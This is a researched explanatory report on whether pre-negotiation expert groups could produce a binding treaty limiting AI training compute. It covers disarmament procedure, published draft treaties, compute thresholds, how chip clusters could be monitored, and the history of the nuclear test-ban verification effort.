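# Do Expert Groups Convened Before Negotiations Lead to Binding Treaties on AI Compute?

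## Expert groups, negotiating mandates and binding treaties

Before states negotiate a treaty on a technical subject, they often ask experts to identify what it would have to settle: what to limit, how to define it, and how each party could check that the others comply (verification). A body that does this work before negotiations begin can be called an "expert scoping group", though this is a description, not a legal term. One long-lived example is a group, mostly of seismologists, that worked from 1976 to 1996 on how to detect nuclear tests. According to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), governments had little or no interest in a treaty banning such tests when the group started.

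Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A treaty on it might set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, such as a duty to notify other states or a ban. No such treaty exists. Whether convening a group of experts before any negotiation would make one more likely depends on what the experts are allowed to do and who makes the decisions after they report.

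### Kinds of expert body

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties, set up the seismologists' group when the Conference had another name. Governments sent the experts, and the group reported to the Conference. The group's narrow task was to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system", and its research agenda had no connection to political negotiations. Expert groups of this sort study a topic and make recommendations to whoever created them. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, notes that they have no mandate to negotiate.

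A group of governmental experts is more political. The UN Secretary-General appoints it to study an issue, and it reports to the General Assembly, according to NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*. Governments choose the experts. For a recent group on weapons in outer space, states nominated them at the Secretary-General's invitation. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the group was to work by consensus, "without prejudice to national positions in future negotiations". A government could therefore accept the group's report and still oppose the report's ideas in later negotiations.

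It is not always clear whether members of an expert group speak for themselves or for their governments. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on advancing responsible state behaviour in cyberspace* describes the 25 members of the 2019–21 cyber group as working in a personal capacity. But Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who both work at UNODA, observe in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that such groups increasingly serve as negotiating forums between governments, and that one expert's objection has sometimes prevented a substantive report. The groups can recommend even elements of a future treaty, but only if every member agrees. The group on autonomous weapons is unusual because all the parties to the convention under which it meets are members, which makes it closer to a conference of states than to a panel.

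A scientific assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reports on the state of knowledge. The UN now has one for AI. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel issues a yearly summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Under that wording, the panel could describe how fast training compute is growing but could hardly advise states to cap it.

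Experts also work inside negotiations. Under the rules of procedure of the Conference on Disarmament (2003), member states may create technical groups and define their mandates when they see a basis for negotiating a draft treaty. These experts belong to national delegations, speak for their governments, and draft treaty text or annexes. States have already decided to seek a treaty by then, so the experts work on making it function.

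Track-two talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from different countries, are the furthest removed from government. The organiser, often a think tank or university, chooses the participants. They speak for themselves and can recommend anything, but states don't have to respond. VERTIC's own workshops in 2017 only loosely fit this type because half of the 33 participants came from governments. The participants were researchers, diplomats and policymakers from eleven countries, who attended in a personal capacity and could use what they heard but not attribute it.

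A group of governmental experts cannot issue a substantive finding that one of its members rejects, but the governments concerned have already vetted the findings it does issue. A scientific panel or a track-two meeting is more independent and can speak more freely, but governments do not agree to anything by receiving its report.

### From study to a treaty in force

*Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (Cartagena, 2019) says that in 1978 the General Assembly endorsed a division of labour between deliberative bodies, which discuss and recommend, and negotiating bodies, which write treaties. A discussion mandate lets a body examine a subject without drafting treaty text, while a negotiating mandate instructs it to produce an agreement and sets the agreement's scope.

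The full route looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who decides | By what rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to study | General Assembly, Conference on Disarmament, or parties to an existing treaty | A vote in the Assembly; consensus in the Conference; the treaty's own practice elsewhere |
| Expert report | Members of the group | Consensus, in a group of governmental experts |
| Discussion mandate | The body that will hold the discussion, or its parent | That body's rule |
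| Negotiating mandate | The General Assembly, a standing forum, or states that convene their own conference | That body's rule |
| Draft text | Delegations of the negotiating states | The rules of the negotiation |
| Adoption | The negotiating states, or the General Assembly | Consent of all; two thirds at a conference, unless it chooses another rule; a vote in the Assembly |
| Signature | Each government | Its own choice |
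| Ratification | Each state, usually after approval at home | Its own constitution |
| Entry into force | No further decision | The conditions in the treaty |

Real cases skip, merge or repeat steps. In 2013, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons combined a decision to study with a discussion mandate. They asked their chair to convene experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

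The last four steps, adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force, are easy to confuse. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording but binds nobody. Signing a treaty that requires ratification shows that a state is willing to continue, and obliges it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval before ratification gives governments time to win domestic approval and pass the necessary laws. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met. These commonly include a set number of ratifications, and some treaties also require particular states to ratify. This can take years. The nuclear test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and five years later the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2001) was still considering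 how to speed up ratifications so that the treaty could take effect.

### What a negotiating mandate fixes

On 25 January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament told a committee to "negotiate intensively" a "comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty" that would be "universal" and "multilaterally and effectively verifiable". ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reprints the full mandate, which is only a few paragraphs long.

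Several of those words reflected decisions. "Negotiate" meant that states would no longer merely study the subject, and "treaty" ruled out a political declaration. "Universal" meant that the ban was intended for all states, not only those with nuclear weapons, and "verifiable" committed the drafters to some system of checks. The mandate also required the committee to take the seismologists' work into account, set up at least two working groups (one on verification, one on legal and institutional issues) and report on progress before the end of the 1994 session.

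The mandate set no deadline. Non-aligned states wanted the treaty finished by April 1995, but the nuclear-weapon states refused any timetable. The mandate also did not define "comprehensive", and this omission proved harder to resolve. France and the United Kingdom wanted to allow safety tests in exceptional circumstances, and China wanted to keep explosions for civil engineering. The United States was prepared to treat a nuclear yield equal to 1.8 kg of TNT as zero, while France reportedly wanted to allow 100 to 300 tons. Delegations proposed a dozen formulas for entry into force, and they had not agreed whether a new organisation or the existing International Atomic Energy Agency should run the verification system. By September 1994 the draft ran to 95 pages, with over a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. According to ACRONYM, most of the brackets marked small drafting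 differences, but the few political ones concerned the treaty's central issues.

A mandate to negotiate "verifiable limits on training compute" could leave just as much open, including the number at which the limit applies.

Mandates can also lapse. The Conference on Disarmament must agree on a new programme of work every year, and since the mid-1990s members have expected that programme to contain the negotiating mandates. Cartagena recounts that a committee on fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, worked for three weeks in 1998 until the session ended. The following year, states could not agree to revive it.

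### Consensus and voting

The Conference takes all its decisions by consensus, procedural ones included. Changing the rule would itself take consensus.

Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity because a state can consent by staying silent. A state can therefore let a text through while disliking parts of it. Ebo and Prizeman describe a growing habit among states of joining a consensus and then "dissociating" from particular paragraphs, which they do not regard as binding on them. Defenders of the rule argue that security agreements work only if the states that must carry them out accept them. Critics, Mexico prominent among them, call it a veto. Cartagena argues that the rule's effect depends on the forum, since it forces states to accommodate one another where they want an agreement but preserves the status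 quo where they are competing. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

One member cannot block a decision in the General Assembly. Each member has one vote, and decisions require a two-thirds majority on important questions such as peace and security and a simple majority on others, according to the United Nations' *About the General Assembly*. The United States objected to the UN's AI panel, as the Inquirer reported, but the Assembly still appointed the members.

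States have used that difference to rescue treaties. The Conference negotiated the test-ban treaty, but the Assembly adopted it, with India voting against. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Within days, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

Even when a treaty is adopted by vote, it creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). In 2017 a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-weapon state had taken part in the negotiations. Ebo and Prizeman accept that voting may suit some humanitarian rules, but think that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. A limit on training compute looks much more like the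 nuclear case, since it would have little effect without the few states where developers train the largest models.

### Binding treaties and political declarations

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. A political declaration records what governments say they intend to do but does not legally oblige them to do it.

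A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a binding treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is not. A binding treaty requires that the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, and their intention can be hard to establish, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so even a large majority for a limit on compute would not by itself oblige anyone to observe it.

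Talks that set out to produce a treaty can end in a declaration. States initially envisaged the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms as a negotiation on a legally binding instrument, but it adopted a programme of political commitments by consensus. Governments can act on such texts at once, without ratification, which is an advantage in a fast-moving field. But these texts are not binding treaties, and counting them as successes would make expert groups look more effective than they are.

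### The claim in four premises

The case for convening experts on compute rests on four premises:

1. **Experts can settle what is verifiable.** They can establish, to the satisfaction of governments that distrust each other, which limits outsiders could check and by what means.
2. **Their report produces a negotiating mandate.** States that have read it move from discussing the subject to instructing a body to write a treaty.
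3. **The mandate produces a treaty in force.** Negotiators agree a text, and enough states ratify it, including those whose conduct it is meant to limit.
4. **AI compute is like the cases where this happened.** Whatever made expert work useful for nuclear tests or ozone-depleting chemicals is also present for AI training.

The first three form a chain, so the whole sequence can be unlikely even if each link is likely. If, for illustration, each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous one had held, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A low overall probability would not refute the claim, because an expert group could be worth convening even if it only raised the odds of a treaty from very poor to poor. It would be a more serious objection if governments convened such groups mainly when they were already heading for a treaty,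 because the group would then precede the treaty without causing it.

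## What a treaty limiting AI training compute would have to settle

An expert group on training compute could begin with treaties researchers have already drafted. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above a fixed amount of compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty. Developers could still train large models under this treaty, but public AI safety institutes could have a model's development paused if they judged its risks unacceptable.

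The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Their draft still helps show what experts would have to study, because anyone who writes treaty articles has to settle questions that a general call for limits can leave open.

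### Why limit compute

Governments worry about what a model can do, so limiting capabilities would be more direct than limiting compute, and Scher and colleagues would prefer it. But a developer can estimate compute before training a model, while nobody can confidently predict the model's capabilities that early. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, a regularity known as a scaling law. Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth examining.

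Compute is also easier to control than software or ideas because it requires physical chips that few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of chipmaking machine. They add that China is developing its own supply chain.

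The main objection to compute thresholds is that scaling laws describe past results and may not hold, so a model below the threshold could be dangerous and one above it could be harmless. Some researchers want to add other measures, but each has problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that model architecture is hard to quantify and that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) rises with compute but is harder to monitor. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes expected capabilities in its threshold but admits that these are hard to predict. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "necessary if imperfect", and all three drafts rely on them.

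### What to count

Counting operations is complicated because chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths. A 32-bit number is more precise than a 16-bit or 8-bit one, but slower to process. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting operations of other lengths. Read literally, his draft would not count any operations in a training run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic.

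Scher and colleagues propose that a developer calculate both the actual number of training operations and the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, and that the higher figure count. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would speed up training but wouldn't reduce the total.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as training. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. They then adjust the model through post-training, for example by rewarding good answers. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses compute. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training and inference. The MIRI draft defines training as any process that changes a model's parameters, which excludes writing better prompts.

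That draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft would allow, and had published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training.

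Even this careful text applies its thresholds to each training run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could split one large job into many small ones, each below the reporting threshold. Specialists could find and fix this sort of problem before diplomats met.

### Where the threshold lies

Among the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues found, the threshold at which rules would begin to apply varies by a factor of ten thousand, from Miotti's 10²¹ FLOP to PauseAI's 10²⁵. Domestic rules have started at or above the top of that range. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training above 10²⁶. These domestic rules impose duties on developers but do not ban anything.

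| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight starts at | 10²¹ FLOP | A number that AI safety institutes choose | 10²² FLOP |
| Ban starts at | 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed number; institutes can require a pause | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training |
| Who can change the numbers | A yearly conference of the parties, and later an agency | AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
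| Exceptions | None | None for an international laboratory | The technical body can grant them, subject to the same veto |

A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered models already in use in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, but they deliberately chose a low threshold. They argue that nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and that setting the threshold too high could be an irreversible mistake. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute each year. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap warships they already had.

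If a treaty left the compute threshold to safety institutes, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, states could sign before specialists had settled how to calculate it. But a government would then be joining without knowing which of its companies' models the treaty covered, so it might well refuse or insist on a veto over the institutes.

Experts could tell governments how many existing models exceed a given threshold, what training at that level costs and how capable the resulting models are. They could not derive the right threshold from those facts alone, because it also depends on how much risk governments will accept and how much economic benefit they will give up.

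### Which chips to cover

Nobody can count operations on a machine they don't know about, so a treaty also has to limit how many chips can go unmonitored. Miotti proposes that states report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware but does not say how large.

Scher and colleagues' 2025 text defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The owner of a covered cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the connections between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Because the rule depends on computing capacity, the parties would not have to settle exactly what makes a chip an "AI chip", a category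 that the drafters admit has no clear boundary.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating but would require inspectors to look for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit of 16 is well inside the range where they doubt enforcement would work, and they suggest it might have to fall to 8.

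### How long 16 chips would need

Whether 16 unmonitored chips are too many depends on how quickly they could reach a training threshold. The theoretical maximum for 16 H100s in BF16, a 16-bit format, is:

16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

This is the "dense" figure, which excludes a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share they achieve is called utilisation. At 40 per cent, the cluster performs about 6.33 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives:

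- 10²² ÷ (6.33 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.58 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (6.33 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 158 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues give much shorter times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100, and utilisation of 50 per cent instead of 40. Together these make the cluster 2.5 times as fast (2 × 1.25). They call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Negotiators should probably plan on the shorter times, since someone trying to evade the treaty would use the fastest method available.

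The same calculation for larger clusters shows why finding them matters so much:

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (BF16, 40%) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (BF16, 40%) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 293 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |

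A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban within a month on either set of assumptions. The drafters are unsure whether anyone could find a cluster of that size.

### Finding the chips

Each government would have to find the chips held by companies and individuals on its territory, and the other parties would need to know that it wasn't hiding any of its own. Checking for hidden government chips is harder because the government could obstruct the search.

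Large data centres can be detected by their power supply. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. That much power requires transmission lines visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres. Satellites become less useful at around 1,000 chips. Below that, investigators would rely more on sales records, interviews with technicians and ordinary police work.

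Sales records could also help to expose secret state projects, since even a classified programme probably bought its chips from a known supplier. But the records have gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each.

New chips are easier to track because they come from few factories. The MIRI draft would have monitors track each AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Production would have to stop wherever monitors could not do this.

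### Declarations

Under the MIRI draft, each state has 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state must update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The drafters also discuss a staged version that starts with the largest sites.

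Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, developers would also have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. In effect, a company in either country would need the other country's consent to start such a run. The draft tries to protect secrets by keeping the data on site or in an approved secure system and recording who looks at it. Even so, this provision may be one of the hardest for either government to accept.

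Scholefield and colleagues describe a lighter system in which companies that rent out computing power would report how much each customer uses and check who their customers are, as banks do. They think governments could introduce such rules now. But the system depends on the companies cooperating with the authorities, and it would reveal little about a government that ran its own data centres.

### Monitoring what chips do

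Declared chips can still be used for forbidden purposes. Inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from the permitted use of an existing one, ideally without seeing military secrets or private data.

Some methods work from outside the chip. Monitors can measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also limit the speed of the connections between chips. According to Scher and colleagues, training with the algorithms of 2025 required much faster connections than inference did, so slow cables would effectively prevent training while still allowing inference.

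These methods need no new chips, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms warns that indirect methods like these are hard to make robust against an adversary, especially as algorithms become more efficient and distributed training improves. It recommends research on secure chips instead.

Such chips would have built-in monitoring mechanisms that could report what the chip was doing or let an outside authority switch it off. These mechanisms are not ready. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by other researchers that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms able to withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Installing the mechanisms would take a further period, perhaps one to two years to retrofit existing chips or about four to introduce new ones. Scholefield and colleagues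 call for more research into whether hardware methods are technically feasible.

Until then, the MIRI draft relies on human inspectors, who would have continuous access to declared sites. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft allows less intrusive arrangements at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and acknowledges that some parties might consider this unfair.

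Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for a dangerous purpose. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. They expected monitoring inference to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. An expert group would have to check whether their judgement about existing models still held before adopting the rest of the design.

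### Inspections and informants

The remaining problem is undeclared sites. Under the MIRI draft, a country can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the request succeeds, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving each country an independent verification effort, including its own satellites and spies. Still, better sensors would not stop either country from refusing an inspection, and these two have the most to hide from each other.

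Informants could reveal violations that satellites miss. The draft bars retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, and offers asylum to them and their families. Secret large-scale training would need engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. These protections would help less if the government itself were running the secret project and could stop people from leaving the country.

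The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* introduces a comparison of eight proposals for enforcing limits on training compute. It raises the possibility that every policy has a breaking point, a size of training run below which enforcement fails. If so, experts could help more by estimating that size than by judging whether compute limits in general are verifiable.

### A loophole in the cluster rule

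In April 2026 MIRI changed its draft after finding that someone might evade it with many small clusters. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that proposals to govern compute often assume the most advanced training needs large, detectable clusters, but newer methods could let developers spread the work across many sites.

In distributed training, small groups of chips, called nodes, each process a different part of the training data and exchange their results over the internet. The MIRI draft has always prohibited this, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but violations are hard to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that an evader could collect thousands of chips in nodes that each stayed below the reporting limit. If inspectors found one node,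 its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

The drafters had considered this possibility when they chose the limit of 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. They relied on the common view that ordinary connections are too slow for training large models. To test this view, a MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well distributed training would work at scales nobody had tried.

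As a result, a cluster now counts as covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Memory matters because it determines how large a model a node can hold. Under the old rule, which counted only computing capacity, an evader could have chosen chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed and fitted more of them into each node without having to register it.

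MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many nodes. Its description of the loophole as closed seems too strong, because a government that badly wanted such a model could afford to pay twice as much. The larger number of nodes is the better protection, because technicians would have to visit each of tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the network. The estimates also come from a simulation that extrapolates beyond existing experiments.

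If training can work over slow connections, limiting the connections inside declared data centres may also be a less reliable way to prevent it.

A few months of research found a weakness in a detailed text, and adding a few words reduced it, which is a good example of what technical work can do before negotiations. The change was easy to make because the institute was amending its own proposal. Once states had ratified a treaty, the same change would have required their agreement, unless the treaty let a technical body make it.

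### Who can grant exceptions

Some large training runs may be harmless or useful. The technical body in the MIRI draft could permit them, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. In an emergency, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Specialists would run the system day to day, but the United States and China could each overrule them.

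Other proposals make an exception for a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Their own treaty has no such exemption. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a global AI project could become powerful compared with any one of the states that created it. Governments would have to decide who controlled the laboratory and who could use its models, and neither question is mainly technical.

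### How the limits end

Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Under his treaty, the parties only promise to negotiate the creation of that agency. The treaty would enter into force after any two states ratified it, so it could take effect without the United States or China. Any party could leave with six months' notice.

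The MIRI agreement has no end date. One suggested condition for lifting its restrictions is that researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A state that wanted to leave before then would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. Other states could still act against it afterwards, with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage withdrawal, but they might also discourage governments from joining.

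Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and should end. Most of their exit provisions deal with a state that wants to leave before that point. For a compute treaty, Finke compared several conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for advanced AI would be a more accurate guide, but it is harder to measure and has little precedent in treaties.

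Finke therefore recommends starting with limits and working out the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose them. If the parties could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke also considered requiring an expert council's approval to relax the limits. But governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or might weigh unemployment differently against the risk of a catastrophe, and they would be less likely to join if experts could overrule them.

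Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. The shorter period is meant for a case in which a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. A 12-month period gives the remaining parties longer to make sure that a departing state cannot race ahead of them. An expert group could supply the construction times, but governments would have to decide whether they were more worried about states outside the treaty or about members leaving it.

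## Can experts settle what is verifiable? The nuclear test ban

Governments have twice asked scientists to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958 a conference in Geneva agreed on a monitoring system in less than two months, but by the following January the United States was disputing its findings. A group of seismologists started in 1976 and worked for 20 years, and the 1996 test-ban treaty includes a network based on its design.

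Underground tests were the difficult part both times. Monitors can detect a nuclear explosion in the air from its radioactive debris and sound waves, and one in the sea from sound waves in the water. A bomb buried deeply enough releases no debris, so monitors have to rely on seismic waves (vibrations that travel through the ground), which earthquakes also produce.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

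In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, because it feared that inspectors would spy. The United States wanted controls first, because it feared that the Soviet Union would test in secret. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), President Eisenhower proposed technical talks in April 1958 despite this disagreement, and Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, but accepted in May.

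Soviet officials saw the meeting of experts as a formality before an inevitable treaty, while American officials expected the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Their delegations reflected this difference. James Fisk led the American delegation, which included two other scientists, about a dozen physicists and seismologists as advisers, and three fairly junior observers from the State Department. Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyen Tsarapkin, who later represented his country in the treaty negotiations. Sir William Penney headed the British delegation.

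The conference opened on 1 July 1958. The experts found few problems with detecting tests in the atmosphere or the oceans. For underground tests, they had data from a single nuclear explosion, Rainier, which the United States had carried out in Nevada the previous September. Its yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. The Soviet experts believed they could fill the gaps with data from ordinary explosives. The Americans replied that the Rainier measurements were too inconsistent to extrapolate from.

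Monitors also had to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the experts accepted only the "first motion" test for doing so. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some stations. The test needs clear signals at several stations. Because anyone could reverse the recorded direction at most stations by switching a few wires, Western experts refused to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

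The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify:

| Proposal | Network | What its supporters expected for underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to hear atmospheric tests | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
| American study | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about 10 seismometers, and 10 ships | Identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more, and a few of 1 kiloton |

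On 21 August the conference ended with agreement on a system based on Penney's British proposal. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent of events. The Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. The experts did not settle who would decide whether to inspect. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, but the Soviet Union wanted a commission to consider each case and every member to have a veto.

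Political talks followed quickly. On 22 August Eisenhower proposed that negotiations begin on 31 October, and they did. He also offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did not resume its own. All three nuclear powers tested intensively in the ten weeks before the talks began.

The negotiators then argued for three weeks about the agenda before going ahead without one. The first Soviet draft had five short articles and relied on the experts' network for verification. The Western delegations rejected it, partly because it created no organisation to run the network and partly because they were not fully confident that it would work as well as the experts had estimated.

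### New data and the muffled explosion

On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that underground tests the United States had carried out in October 1958, part of the Hardtack II series, had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. A 5-kiloton explosion therefore resembled a smaller earthquake than they had expected, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. The Americans now thought that the Geneva system could identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5.

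Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon gave Congress even more discouraging figures. The experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that monitors could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. Romney estimated 700 to 3,000, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

This revision also depended on very little evidence. The Hardtack series included eight underground explosions, but only two produced enough seismic data to evaluate the system. Soviet experts first refused to consider the data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer the conference had specified. Their later objections were better. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, the logarithmic scale seismologists use for the size of an event. Seismic waves also arrive weakly at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres,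 so including stations in this "shadow zone" lowered the average magnitude. The Americans insisted on including those stations, and the Soviet experts wanted to leave them out.

A second American finding was harder to answer with better measurements. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity could muffle the test. If the cavity is big enough, the rock around it springs back instead of permanently deforming, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter thought this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner estimated that a cavity would make an explosion look about ten times smaller, so a 20-kiloton bomb would look like a 2-kiloton one.

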